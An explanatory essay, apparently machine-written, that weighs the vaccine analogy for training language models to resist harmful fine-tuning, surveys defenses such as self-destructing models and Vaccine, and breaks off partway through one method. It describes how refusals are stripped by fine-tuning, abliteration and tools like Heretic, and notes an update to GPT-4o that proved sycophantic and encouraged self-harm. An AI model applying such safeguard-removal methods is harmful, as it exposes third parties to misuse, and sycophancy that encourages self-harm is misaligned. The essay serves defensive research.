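# Attacker Control of Training and the Limits of the Vaccine Analogy for AI Models

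## What a vaccine does, and what a fine-tuner can do to a model

In AI safety research, immunization means training a model before release so that later harmful training fails or becomes expensive. Researchers borrowed the word from medicine, and some call the protective training a vaccine. Developers teach language models to decline certain requests, such as for help with a phishing campaign, but a fairly short run of further training can undo that teaching. Whether the medical word fits depends on how vaccines protect people, what a model physically is, and who gets to train it.

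### How a vaccine works

A vaccine exposes the body to a harmless stand-in for a disease-causing organism. Its active ingredient is an antigen, which CDC's *Explaining How Vaccines Work* defines as any substance that causes the immune system to begin producing antibodies, the proteins that identify and neutralize foreign material. The antigen may be a weakened or killed virus or bacterium, a piece of one, or an inactivated toxin. WHO's *How do vaccines work?* explains that newer vaccines instead contain instructions the body uses to make the antigen. The recipient's own immune cells, rather than the vaccine material, fight infection. They respond to the vaccine much as they would to a first real infection, and the response takes some time.

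After vaccination, the body stores immune memory in living cells. *Perspectives on the Development of Immune Memory Associated with Vaccination* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists memory T cells, memory B cells and long-lived plasma cells. The plasma cells, in places such as the bone marrow, secrete the antibodies that first meet a returning pathogen. Memory B cells then multiply quickly and produce a response to the original pathogen and its variants. This memory outlasts the antigen because the body maintains the cells. Two of its signaling proteins, interleukin-7 and interleukin-15, help memory T cells survive and slowly renew their numbers. Protection can last for years or decades, and for life after smallpox vaccination.

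According to WHO, no single vaccine works 100% of the time, some need several doses, and antibodies to one pathogen generally do little against another unless the two are closely related. Older people often build weaker immune memory. But the body maintains the protection itself, and the clinic that gave the injection does nothing more unless a booster is due.

### Weights, refusals and fine-tuning

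A language model is stored as a file of numbers, called weights, that determine its behavior. The computer turns a text into numbers, multiplies them through layer after layer of weights, and gets a probability for each possible next piece of text. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two models that anyone can download. The larger has 116.8 billion weights in 36 layers. Its file is 60.8 GiB, and it fits on a single graphics processor with 80 GB of memory, while the smaller model runs on machines with as little as 16 GB. Training the larger model took 2.1 million processor-hours, but copying it takes only as long as downloading any other file of that size.

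Developers make such a file in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a collection of trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words). Post-training then shapes how it answers, and at this stage OpenAI taught the gpt-oss models to refuse a wide range of content, such as illicit advice. Traditional refusal training teaches the model to either comply with a request or decline it. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes the approach OpenAI adopted for GPT-5, which rewards the model for helpfulness and penalizes it in proportion to the severity of any harm in its output, so a borderline question can get a partial answer. Both methods adjust the same billions of numbers that store the model's knowledge of grammar and chemistry, so the model has no separate component for refusal.

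Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data. The trainer supplies prompts with the desired answers, then repeatedly measures how improbable the model makes those answers and adjusts the weights slightly to make them more probable. Training starts from the existing weights Φ₀ and ends at Φ₀ + ΔΦ, where ΔΦ is the change that fits the new examples. A hospital that wants discharge letters in its house style and a fraudster who wants phishing messages use the same procedure with different data. Fine-tuning is harmful when it removes a model's safeguards or teaches the model a harmful task.

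Changing every weight of a large model takes a great deal of memory. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced the shortcut that has since become the usual way around this, low-rank adaptation. They freeze an original weight matrix W₀, with d rows and k columns, and train only two thin matrices whose product they add to it:

W = W₀ + BA, where B is d × r, A is r × k, and r is far smaller than d or k.

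Their main example was GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model with 175 billion weights, in which such a matrix measures 12,288 by 12,288 and holds about 151 million numbers. With r = 4, A and B together hold 98,304. B starts at zero, so the add-on, or adapter, changes nothing until training begins. Hu and colleagues adapted only two of the matrices in each layer's attention block, which cut the file stored for each task from 350 GB to 35 MB and the memory needed for training from 1.2 TB to 350 GB. The user can keep the adapter separate and swap it for another, or add it permanently into the weights, which leaves an ordinary model that runs at the same speed as before.

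*LoRA Without Regret*, a study by the AI company Thinking Machines, compared adapters of rank 1 to 512 (the r above) with full fine-tuning on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. On small and medium-sized instruction and reasoning datasets, adapters applied to all layers did as well as full fine-tuning. They fell behind once the data exceeded what the adapter could hold. In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, where each attempt yields very little information, even rank 1 was enough. The tasks were benign, but the results are relevant to harmful fine-tuning, which often needs only a small dataset.

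### Who runs the training

With a fine-tuning API, the customer supplies the data and the provider runs the training. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes a process in which the customer uploads a file of at least 10 example conversations (OpenAI reports improvements with 50 to 100), picks a base model and starts a job. OpenAI updates the weights on its own machines and returns an identifier that the customer can use to query the changed model. The customer never receives the weights. Adapters suit this service well because a single server can keep many customers' versions in memory at once.

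OpenAI is closing its own fine-tuning service. On May 7, 2026, it shut the service to organizations that had never used it. It narrowed access again on July 2, and will stop accepting new jobs from the remaining customers on January 6, 2027. Customers can keep using models they have already fine-tuned until OpenAI retires the base models.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) defines open-weight models as those whose weights the public can download. Anyone with a copy can run it on private hardware, train it on any data by any method, edit the weights directly, and pass the result on. Developers can ship filters with the model to catch harmful inputs and outputs, but users can easily switch them off. After release, the developer can no longer see how the model is used, and nobody can recall the published weights. A closed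 model's developer can see who is using it and for what, and can update, restrict or withdraw it, as the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* points out in an analysis of terrorist misuse.

Casper and colleagues illustrate the difference with two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluation found the new version excessively sycophantic and prone to encourage self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It cannot do the same for gpt-oss-120b, which users were downloading more than three million times a month. On the day of release, OpenAI acknowledged that determined attackers could fine-tune the gpt-oss models to bypass refusals, and that it would have no way to add mitigations or revoke access.

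### The analogy, part by part

| Part | Vaccinated person | Immunized model |
|---|---|---|
| Host | The person's body | The model |
| Immune system | Immune cells and the antibodies they make | Refusals and learned resistance, stored in the same weights as everything else |
| Pathogen | A virus, bacterium or other germ | Harmful training data |
| Vaccine dose | A harmless antigen, or the blueprint for one | Protective training before release |
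| Later exposure | Infection | Harmful fine-tuning |
| Who maintains the defense | The person's own body | Behind an API: the provider. After open release: whoever holds the copy, attackers included |

A provider that hosts a model and finds its defense weakened can retrain the model, restore an older version or refuse the next fine-tuning job. Only the holder can take these steps for a downloaded copy, and a holder who wants the safeguard gone has no reason to.

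The immune-system row fits awkwardly in both settings. The body keeps replenishing memory cells, whereas a model's weights stay as the last training run left them. The weights have the advantage of not degrading with age, but nothing in the file repairs them.

### Other things that go by the name "vaccine"

Machine-learning researchers use the word "vaccine" for methods that have little in common. In *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*, Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025) follow the medical analogy most literally, applying it to misinformation. They argue that models learn patterns common in false claims, such as vague appeals to unnamed experts, invented citations and questions with false premises, and that deleting particular false statements from the training data would leave those patterns behind. They instead fine-tune models on false claims that fact-checkers have debunked,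 each marked as false and paired with a correction. The idea draws on inoculation theory in psychology, which holds that people exposed to a weakened form of a persuasive attack are better at resisting the full version.

The proposal has four design rules. The dose of falsehoods should be about 5–10% of fine-tuning tokens, since too little has no effect and too much risks teaching the model to produce misinformation. Every falsehood needs a clear label, because unlabeled ones would harm the model instead of protecting it. Developers must keep the falsehoods separate from the data that the model learns as fact. The falsehoods must also cover a wide range of topics, languages and styles of deception. Since new hoaxes keep appearing, Raza and colleagues also expect models to need boosters, though they don't specify how often.

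To test the idea, the researchers fine-tuned four open-weight models of 3.8 to 8 billion weights on 30,609 truthful question-and-answer pairs mixed with 1,611 false claims, which made up 5% of the examples. Average accuracy on TruthfulQA, a benchmark that measures whether a model avoids false claims, rose from 40.1% to 52.5%. The models rejected 76.0% of 200 false claims kept out of the training data, up from 45.8% before fine-tuning. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, dropped by about half a point. The training claims covered politics, health and science, and protection carried over only partly to new subjects. A model trained on health claims alone rejected 84% of health falsehoods, but 62% of political ones and 69% of scientific ones. On one model, raising the share of false claims from 10% to 20% increased the rejection rate by 1.5 points but lowered the MMLU score by almost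 two points.

Those gains are large, but the models were small even when the proposal appeared, and the researchers expect the right dose to vary with scale. The gains also have little bearing on tampering, because the three experiments test resistance to persuasive false claims in prompts. None of them retrains a treated model to find out whether the resistance survives.

Two papers from February 2024 apply the vaccine analogy to harmful fine-tuning, but they start from different settings. In *Vaccine*, Huang, Hu and Liu (2024) write for the provider of a hosted fine-tuning service. A customer uploads a dataset that includes some harmful examples. The provider trains a model on it, serves the result, and may be liable for what the model produces. Their defense makes the model's internal representations less sensitive to later disturbance. The provider applies it once, during safety training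 and before any customer uploads data, because adding heavy computation to every job would cost too much.

Rosati and colleagues (2024), in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, also mention the hosted case, in which the attacker buys training from the defender. But they focus on defenders who have no control over fine-tuning because the developer has published the weights or someone has stolen them, and they define immunization by conditions that refer to the attacker's training budget. An attacker who has the weights can change the model's architecture, its training objective and the way it runs. A defense that withstands a few bad examples in a customer's upload, when the provider runs the training, has not yet been tested against that attacker.

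## The argument that control of training breaks the analogy

The main argument against the vaccine analogy concerns who controls the defense once an attack begins. It has five premises.

1. The vaccinated person's own immune system carries out the protection, and the pathogen does not own that system.
2. An open-weight model keeps its protection in its weights, and an attacker who has the weights can rewrite them.
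3. The defender acts once, before release, and nothing enforces the defense afterwards.
4. The attacker chooses the training data, the objective, the optimizer (the rule that turns measured errors into changes in the weights) and how long to train.
5. After any failure, the attacker can go back to a saved copy and start again.

*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026), a survey of fifteen defenses, starts from much the same picture. The defender first commits to a fixed defense, and the attacker, who has the released weights, then picks a training budget in response. Even if the defender trains for longer, the attacker can exceed whatever budget the defender prepared for. Each of the fifteen defenses assumes a limited attacker, for example one who disturbs the model only slightly or takes only a few training steps, but a real attacker doesn't have to stay within those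 limits.

The third premise, that nothing in the model opposes fine-tuning as it happens, is the least obvious. During an infection, immune cells find the germ, multiply and kill infected cells. A model has no equivalent defense during fine-tuning. A refusal is text that the model produces in answer to a prompt, so it cannot stop the attacker's training program from changing the model's weights. Immunization can only set the weights the attacker starts from, in the hope that the attacker's likely changes will achieve little or will wreck the model.

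The five premises still don't prove that the defense must fail. Someone who holds a well-encrypted file can rewrite every byte of it, and keep as many backup copies as they like, without ever learning what it contains. Control alone is not enough, so the argument needs a sixth premise, that some series of changes within the attacker's means leads from the released weights to a model that is harmful but still capable. Zloczower and colleagues define the attacker's goal this way because a model that agrees to everything but can't write a coherent paragraph is useless. The sixth premise is plainly true for ordinary refusal training, but it remains unproven for every immunized model that anyone might build.

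### Three conclusions of different strength

People draw at least three conclusions from this argument, and they are easy to run together.

The most modest conclusion is that today's methods fail. This is an empirical claim, and the experiments so far support it. In all 72 of the attacks that Zloczower and colleagues ran on defended models, the model was more harmful at the end of training than at release. A better method could overturn this conclusion next year without refuting any of the five premises.

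A stronger conclusion is that immunization can only make an attack more expensive. In their immunization paper, Rosati and colleagues distinguish strong resistance, where a model never becomes harmful however long the attacker trains it, from weak resistance, where it becomes harmful only after a certain amount of training. Strong resistance is impossible against an attacker with unlimited money, who can overwrite every weight and train a new model from scratch. But "only" may mislead, because the premises don't establish how expensive a defense could make the attack. Training the larger gpt-oss model took 2.1 million processor-hours, and a defense that made removing its safeguards take anywhere near that much computation would stop almost everyone.

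The strongest conclusion is that no lasting protection is possible, meaning that an ordinary determined attacker will always have the resources to remove it. Breaking existing defenses, however many, can't establish this, because the claim also covers defenses nobody has invented. Establishing it would take something like an impossibility theorem. The encrypted file is a reason not to assume that lasting protection is impossible.

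The argument supports the second conclusion well and makes the first unsurprising, but it does not establish the third. The second is still enough to weaken the analogy, because repeated exposure to a virus does not by itself wear out a vaccinated person's protection.

### Pathogens that attack the immune system

Some cases in biology don't fit the first premise well. The human immunodeficiency virus (HIV) infects CD4 T cells, which help direct the rest of the immune response. According to *CD4+ T Cell Depletion in Human Immunodeficiency Virus (HIV) Infection*, it preferentially infects the CD4 cells specific to HIV, which are the ones best suited to recognizing it. HIV also inserts its genes into the host's DNA, which is about as close as a pathogen comes to editing the host. *Beyond PrEP*, a 2026 article on the need for an HIV vaccine in Africa, reports that this creates hidden reservoirs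 within days of infection, and that the immune system cannot clear them.

HIV can also erode immunity from an old vaccination. Thomas, Hammarlund and colleagues (2019), in *Loss of Preexisting Immunological Memory Among Human Immunodeficiency Virus–Infected Women*, compared 50 women with HIV to 50 similar women without it. All of them had antibodies from childhood smallpox vaccination. Smallpox is a good test because it has been eradicated, so chance exposure can't refresh immune memory. Drug treatment had brought the infected women's CD4 counts back up, yet the researchers detected CD4 memory of the vaccine in only 2.4% of them, against 20% of the uninfected women. Antibody levels did not measurably decline in the uninfected women, but fell with a half-life of 39 years in the infected women. In ten women the half-life was between 2.6 and 8.5 years. The CD4 result rests on small numbers,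 since the 2.4% was one woman, but the antibody result comes from samples that in most cases spanned more than a decade.

Measles damages the immune system faster. *Measles virus infection diminishes preexisting antibodies that offer protection from other pathogens* (Mina, Kula and colleagues, 2019) reports on 77 unvaccinated Dutch children who caught measles during an outbreak. The researchers tested each child's blood from before the infection and about seven weeks after it for antibodies to fragments of several hundred viruses and some bacteria. The children lost a median of 33% of their existing antibody repertoire after mild measles and 40% after severe measles, with individual losses ranging from 11% to 73%. Uninfected children kept about 90% over similar or longer periods. The total quantity of antibody in the blood did not change, so an ordinary antibody count would have missed the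 loss. Four macaques that the researchers deliberately infected lost 40–60% on average, and the loss was still present five months later.

In a second study from the same month, *Incomplete genetic reconstitution of B cell pools contributes to prolonged immunosuppression*, Petrova, Sawatsky and colleagues (2019) looked at the cells that make the antibodies. They sequenced antibody genes before and after measles, in 26 unvaccinated children by The Hospitalist's account. After measles, the children had fewer memory cells for earlier infections, and the pool of fresh cells that respond to new germs had only partly recovered. In ferrets, a related virus wiped out the protection of an earlier flu vaccine, and the animals became sicker when they next caught influenza. The loss of antibodies is better established than the effect of all this on children's deaths in later years, the size of which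 remains disputed, as Bendel and Matthes (2026) point out in *Why historical data matter for understanding the long-term effects of measles*.

So the first premise is too strong. A pathogen can wreck part of the system that carries out a vaccine's protection, which may make vaccination harder. King, Subra and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid and robust immune response boosting with potent, next-generation adjuvant*, count one success among nine human efficacy trials of HIV vaccines, and in that trial efficacy fell from 60.5% at 12 months to 31.2% after three and a half years. *Progress and Recent Developments in HIV Vaccine Research* adds that no one has recovered from HIV naturally, which leaves vaccine designers without an immune response to copy. These difficulties don't confirm the fine-tuning argument, because HIV's attack on immune cells is only one of several explanations for them. The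 virus also mutates very fast and hides its vulnerable parts behind a coat of sugars.

Measles virus also infects memory cells, yet two doses of vaccine give 97% protection against the disease, according to *Three paradoxical paradigms of measles virus* (Clark and Sinn, 2026). Mina and colleagues detected no harm from the vaccine itself to existing antibodies in the young children they tested. A vaccine can evidently succeed against a pathogen that attacks immune memory, provided that the immune response stops the infection before the damage is done. An immunized model has no response that could stop an attacker's training before it does damage.

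### What a virus cannot do

Even these two viruses do much less damage than a fine-tuner can. They destroy only part of the defense. In the women with HIV, another branch of immune memory, the CD8 T cells, survived about as well as in the controls. After measles, the immune system can still learn. The Dutch children had begun to regain lost antibodies through new exposure to the same germs. Of 19 children whose antibodies to one common adenovirus had risen, eight lived in a single postal district that had only 12 of the 77 measles cases, which suggests that the virus had been spreading there. Clark and Sinn estimate that protective immunity takes two to three years to recover. Researchers have suggested that repeating the routine childhood vaccines after measles may help prevent other infections in the meantime, though no medical guidelines yet cover such patients. Measles also leaves lifelong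 immunity to itself. When it returned to the Faroe Islands in 1846, people who had caught it in the outbreak of 1781 did not fall ill. A model whose refusals have been removed does not recover them on its own, and only the person who removed them is in a position to restore them.

A virus also cannot direct its mutations. It changes through copying errors, most of them useless, and the errors that help it evade immunity may impair it in other ways. Measles is a case where this constraint is tight. Antibodies recognize seven regions on the protein that the virus uses to attach to cells, and in laboratory work at least five of them had to change to make a difference. By then the virus could no longer attach properly to the cells it needs. The researchers put the chance of a dangerous vaccine-evading measles virus emerging by accident at close to zero, and none has appeared in more than sixty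 years of vaccination. Fine-tuning, by contrast, is directed, because each training step calculates which changes to the model lead toward the goal and makes them. Some defenses nevertheless try to impose a similar constraint on the fine-tuner. A self-destruction defense ties harmful ability to general ability, so that training for the first ruins the second, much as the measles virus cannot evade antibodies without losing its ability to attach to cells.

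The attacker also has a saved copy of the model. A person who fights off an infection is usually better prepared for the next one, and the virus that lost is gone. When a training run ruins a downloaded model, it uses up some computing time, but the attacker can start again from the original file, which is no better defended than before, and now knows one thing that doesn't work.

Given these differences, a better first premise would be that a pathogen may damage the immune system but cannot redesign it at will, undo its own failures or prevent others from repairing the damage. The rest of the argument still holds with this change.

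### Immunity as a wall

Some philosophers of biology object to the traditional picture of immunity that this discussion assumes, in which the immune system defends the self against outside invaders. Fagan (2026), in *Immunity for non-experts*, summarizes about two decades of their criticism. Immunologists have since found that the immune system also helps the body develop, repairs wounds, clears dead material and keeps internal conditions steady, all in close connection with the nervous and hormonal systems. Philosophers such as Thomas Pradeu therefore treat defense as one of several overlapping functions. Alfred Tauber goes further and describes the immune self as continually emerging from exchanges between the organism and its surroundings, with no fixed border to guard.

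On this view, the vaccine analogy is flawed even without an attacker. Immunization may build a wall, strong or weak, around a model, but immunity is a continuous, regulated activity. A model's file on a disk is inactive, so even a copy that nobody tampers with lacks what a vaccine trains. This criticism supports the argument from control by explaining why nothing enforces the defense after release.

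Both sides also tend to describe a model's resistance as strong or weak. Fagan draws on Zach and Greslehner, who argue that describing immune responses this way is ambiguous and puts many different properties on one scale. The immune system's performance depends on context and involves tradeoffs, since clearing an infection can damage tissue. Describing models as strongly or weakly resistant invites the same mistake. Rosati and colleagues' definition at least avoids the ambiguity by counting training steps. But the count applies to a particular attack, with its own data and settings, and a model may resist one attack for many steps and another for very few. Fagan allows that immunologists can use the simple words safely because they know what the words leave out, but readers who see a downloadable model described as "immunized" lack that knowledge.

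### Herd immunity

Vaccination also protects people who never had the injection, and this part of the analogy fails most completely. If one measles case would infect R others when nobody is immune, it infects about R(1 − p) when a share p of the population is immune, and the outbreak dies down once this falls below 1. *Investigating immune amnesia after measles virus infection in two West African countries* gives the coverage needed for measles as 92–95%, which corresponds to an R of roughly 12 to 20. Above that coverage, a few susceptible people do little harm because the virus rarely spreads between them.

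Harmful fine-tuning does not spread from model to model, so resistant copies don't block it. Instead, people share the modified model. Suppose 5,000 people try to strip a model of its safeguards, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success. If their attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99%, and that person can upload the result for everybody. The attempts are not really independent, because all the copies are identical. A sound defense would hold against all 5,000 people, but a method that breaks one copy breaks every copy, whereas human immune systems differ from person to person.

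This kind of sharing is already routine. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, an article for the news site Transformer, that in July 2026 the model-sharing platform Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic", which signal that someone has removed the safeguards. Abliteration is a form of training-free tampering, meaning a direct change to a model's weights or internal activity. It grew out of work in 2024 by Andrew Arditi and colleagues, who found that a small part of a model's internals could determine whether it refused a request. Heretic is a tool that removes safety training from mainstream models. When Anthropic tested the open-weight model GLM-5.3 with its safety restrictions removed, the model complied with every harmful request in the set.

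The count identifies models by their labels, which don't show how capable each model is, how many people use it, or whether its original developer had tried to make it resistant. It is therefore strong evidence about distribution, but not evidence that immunization fails. The cybersecurity expert Alan Woodward told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could strip a model themselves, but that there is a gap between doing so and offering such models to everyone on a mass scale. Immunization makes the stripping harder, but people who download the result don't face that difficulty.

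Hosting platforms can restore a little of the protection that herd immunity provides. In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its creator had advertised for offensive hacking. A month later, the site still hosted other stripped models from the same creator, including one that refused only 7.5% of harmful requests in the creator's own tests. Removing a model is closer to quarantine than to vaccination, and it does not affect copies that people have already saved.

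### The owner of the copy

One objection accepts the argument's premises but disputes the word "attacker". Someone who downloads an open-weight model and retrains it is changing a file on their own machine, usually with the developer's permission, and letting people adapt the model is a large part of why developers release weights. A pathogen has no comparable right to alter its host. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote Heretic, calls the safety training it removes "censorship" and told Stokel-Walker that the tool merely turns a model into an answering machine. In *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Chinese-language account of the same reporting, Weidmann adds that most of the demand comes from legitimate research. Woodward, despite his worries, grants in the same account that security professionals can use unrestricted models to investigate weaknesses. Catherine Flick, a professor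 of ethics and games technology, thinks that the benefits do not outweigh the risks and that whoever releases a model loses control of it.

Rosati and colleagues, who took the term immunization furthest, partly concede the point by accepting that "attack" may be an unfair word when developers have put up no defense against fine-tuning and expect people to do it. They keep the word because computer security terms make it easier to state what a defense has to achieve. They also define a harmful dataset as one whose content the defender does not want the model to reproduce. The same training file can therefore be harmful to one developer and acceptable to another, unlike a measles virus, which makes people ill regardless of what anyone thinks of it.

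The objection is right about the medical analogy. A vaccine protects the person who receives it, whereas immunizing a released model protects third parties, such as the people a fraudster would otherwise cheat. It also works against the wishes of the person who holds the copy, which makes it more like a speed limiter on a truck than a vaccine. Fagan's advice for explaining immunity to the public begins with the idea that immunity is yours, but that idea does not apply to a safeguard inside a downloaded model.

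The objection is much weaker as a general defense of removing models' safeguards. Owning a truck does not settle whether the owner may remove its speed limiter, and rights over a file do not include a right to harm other people with it. The objection also does not cover people who steal unreleased weights, or customers of a fine-tuning API, who never hold the weights. Nor does it change how the argument works.

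If most people who fine-tune a model are entitled to do so, a defense that blocks all further training fails them, even if it stops attackers. Rosati and colleagues list continued trainability on harmless tasks as desirable but optional, because requiring it might rule out promising methods. They also warn that people who cannot adapt an immunized model for ordinary work would have a reason to break its defenses or share models that were never immunized.

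## The case for immunization as a cost to the attacker

People who build these defenses mostly concede that an attacker with the weights and unlimited money can undo any of them. But they argue that every real attacker has limited money, data, skill and patience, and that a safeguard that takes more than that to remove will stop that attacker, even if one with more resources could get through. They would count a model as immunized if even the easiest successful attack requires more resources than the people worth worrying about have. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) adds a legal motive. Tort law, the law of civil wrongs, expects AI developers to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, and those precautions need not be perfect.

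### Making the released model worth no more than random numbers

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) introduced the idea in *Self-Destructing Models*. They assumed, pessimistically, that the weights of powerful models eventually get out. Meta had given its Llama model only to people who agreed to its terms, but copies soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. People can ignore licenses and easily remove safety filters, so Henderson and colleagues wanted a last layer of defense in the weights themselves. They also warned that regulators might restrict open release if people regularly used open models to cause harm, so even an imperfect barrier could help keep models open.

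A pretrained model is useful to an attacker because it saves effort compared with a model whose weights are random numbers. Henderson and colleagues try to remove that saving for one harmful task and keep it for everything else, which they call task blocking. If the attacker has only a few examples of the harmful task, the saving is

data advantage = best score from the released model − best score from a random model,

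where both models train on the same examples, and the attacker tries many training settings for each and keeps the best result. If examples are plentiful, even a random model may learn the task in the end, and what the attacker saves is computation:

compute advantage = computation the random model needs − computation the released model needs,

where both train until they reach the same score. With a fully blocked model the advantage is zero or less, so the attacker may as well throw it away and start afresh.

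This standard also limits what immunization can do. No defense can make an attack cost more than training a new model, because the attacker can always ignore the released one. The limit is often much lower. Henderson and colleagues point out that restricting access to one model achieves little when an equally capable one is freely available, and the same is true of immunizing it.

The training method, meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC), repeatedly simulates the attack. Each round fine-tunes a copy of the model on the harmful task for a few steps, measures how well the copy has learned it, and then changes the original so that the next copy will learn less. Training on a desired task at the same time preserves the model's useful abilities. On a yes-or-no task, a model that can tell the answers apart could still score badly by swapping them, and an attacker could swap them back. The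 method therefore corrects for any swap before measuring what the copy has learned.

Henderson and colleagues tested MLAC on short professional biographies. They wanted a model that could name a person's profession but could not learn to identify the person's gender. Pronouns made gender too easy to identify. A random model passed 90% accuracy with ten examples, so they replaced the pronouns with "they" and "their". They then gave the attacker 50 attempts at finding good training settings and repeated the search six times. The blocked model learned gender about as well as a random model at every amount of data, and it still learned professions well. A simpler method, which tried to erase gender information without simulating any fine-tuning, made no difference.

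Rehearsing 16 steps of an attack was enough to protect against attacks of up to 1,000 steps. This is the paper's most encouraging result, because it suggests the defender doesn't have to rehearse as many steps as the attacker takes. But the model was BERT-tiny, very small even for 2022, and the defender knew the harmful task in advance. Henderson and colleagues also measured only the data advantage and left computation for later work. Computation probably matters more for a modern chatbot, since harmful examples are easy to find.

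### The four immunization conditions

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* turned the cost argument into four conditions: resistance, stability, generalization and trainability. Resistance comes in a strong and a weak form. Write Mₜ for the immunized model after the attacker has trained it for t steps, D for the harmful dataset, f for a measure of harmfulness such as a toxicity classifier's score, and φ for the most harmfulness that the defender will accept. Strong resistance means

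f(Mₜ, D) ≤ φ for every t, however large.

Weak resistance means

f(Mₜ, D) ≤ φ for every t up to B,

where B is a number of training steps that the defender tries to make as large as possible. The defense works if B exceeds the attacker's budget. (The paper itself writes the weak form as maxₜ f(Mₜ, D) ≤ φ. Read literally, that is strong resistance again, since a maximum stays at or below φ only if every value does, but the text around the formula makes the meaning clear.)

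Resistance alone is easy to achieve. As Tamirisa and colleagues note, overwriting the weights with noise would do it, and nobody would want the result. Hence the stability condition,

g(M₀, R) ≈ g(U₀, R),

where U₀ is the model without the defense, M₀ is the immunized model at release, R is a set of harmless tasks and g measures how well a model does on them.

Generalization is necessary because the defender will not have the attacker's exact data. In-domain generalization means that a defense built with some examples of toxic text holds against training on other examples. Cross-domain generalization is harder because the same defense must also hold against other kinds of harmful training, such as training on answers to dangerous questions. Trainability, the optional condition, means that the immunized model can learn a harmless task about as well as the undefended model, in nearly the same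 number of steps.

A strict defender sets φ at the harmfulness of the original model before any attack. Under a looser standard, the defended model only has to be less harmful than the undefended one after the same attack. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* accepts the looser standard as an early research goal but not as an actual defense. A defense that halves harmfulness after an attack meets the looser standard but may still leave a model that helps with most harmful requests.

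### A toy attack in 3 steps or 207

A loss measures how badly a model fits a set of answers, and harmful fine-tuning works by lowering the loss on harmful answers. Suppose this loss starts at 8, and the model counts as harmful once the loss reaches 1. If each training step halves the loss, it falls to 4, then 2, then 1, so the attack takes three steps.

Now suppose a defense changes the starting weights so that each step removes only 1 percent of the loss. After t steps the loss is 8 × 0.99ᵗ, which reaches 1 when t = ln 8 / (−ln 0.99), or about 206.9, so the attack takes 207 steps. The defense has multiplied the number of steps by 69, but that number is still finite, so this is weak resistance with B = 206. Strong resistance would require the loss to level off above 1, for example at 1.5, so that no number of steps could bring it down to 1.

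The speed of learning matters far more here than the initial loss. If each step halves the loss, an attacker who needs to bring it down to 1 takes 3 steps from a loss of 8 and 10 steps from a loss of 800. To hold out against an attacker who can run 1,000 steps, a defender who starts from 8 must keep the loss from falling by more than about 0.2 percent per step.

However, the defender does not fully control that speed, because the attacker chooses the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights. An attacker who takes steps ten times as large might remove 10 percent at a time and finish in 20 steps, which cuts the multiplier from 69 to about 7. The attacker can only increase the step size so far, because very large steps ruin the model. This is why *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* recommends testing a defense at a range of learning rates, from ones too low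 to teach the model anything to ones high enough to ruin it.

A multiplier also means little unless we know what the attack cost originally. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, recall an attack from 2023 that broke the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. Sixty-nine times that is still under $14. A small multiplier usually wouldn't exhaust an attacker's budget either. Zloczower and colleagues quote advice from earlier research on attacking machine-learning systems, that few realistic attackers can run 100 iterations but not 1,000. Tamirisa and colleagues treat the cost of pretraining a model from scratch as out of bounds for the attacker. The range between $14 and that cost is enormous, and the defenders' case depends on raising the cost of an attack well into it.

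### Four templates for a defense

Defenders of a released model cannot act during an attack, so they have to represent it somehow in the training they do beforehand. Zloczower and colleagues sort their fifteen defenses into four templates by how each one represents the attack. A template is a quantity that the defender trains the model to minimize. In the templates, θ is the model's weights and H(θ) is the harmful loss from the toy example. C(θ) is the capability loss, which is low when the model does well on ordinary tasks. A(θ) is the alignment loss, which is C(θ) plus a term that is low when the model refuses harmful prompts. λ, β and α are fixed numbers that set how much each term counts.

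| Template | Quantity to minimize | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| Robust basin | The largest value of A(θ + δ) over all disturbances δ up to a set size, plus λC(θ) | The model stays safe when something disturbs it slightly |
| Information removal | A(θ) − βH(θ) + αP(θ), where P is high when the model's activity on harmful text still has useful structure | The attacker's training has little to build on |
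| Look-ahead | A(θ) + λQ(θ′), where θ′ is the weights after a simulated attack and Q is high when the result suits the attacker | The model is still safe, or no longer useful, after an attack |
| Coupling trap | A(θ) + K(θ), where K is high when the model could learn harm without losing ability | Learning harm damages everything else |

Defenses built on these templates follow one of two strategies. An anchoring defense tries to keep the harmful loss high while the attacker trains. A self-destruction defense lets the harmful loss fall but makes the capability loss rise at the same time. MLAC comes from the paper that coined "self-destructing models", but Zloczower and colleagues class it as anchoring because it tries to stop the model from learning the harmful task rather than ruin the model.

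### Training against the worst small disturbance

Vaccine, the method of Huang and colleagues, belongs to the robust-basin template, although its δ is a disturbance of the model's internal activity rather than its weights. Huang and colleagues had noticed that after fine-tuning on partly harmful data, a model's layers produce different numbers for the same safety examples, and that this drift grows with the share of harmful data. The algebra is short. A layer that multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W produces Wx. If fine-tuning adds a matrix V to W, the layer produces Wx + Vx, and Vx is the drift. Vaccine introduces an artificial drift during safety training so that the model learns to refuse in spite of it. Each training step looks for the most damaging drift of a given size:

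1. Run a batch of harmful prompts with safe answers through the model. For every layer l, calculate the gradient gₗ, which measures how the loss responds to small changes in that layer's output.
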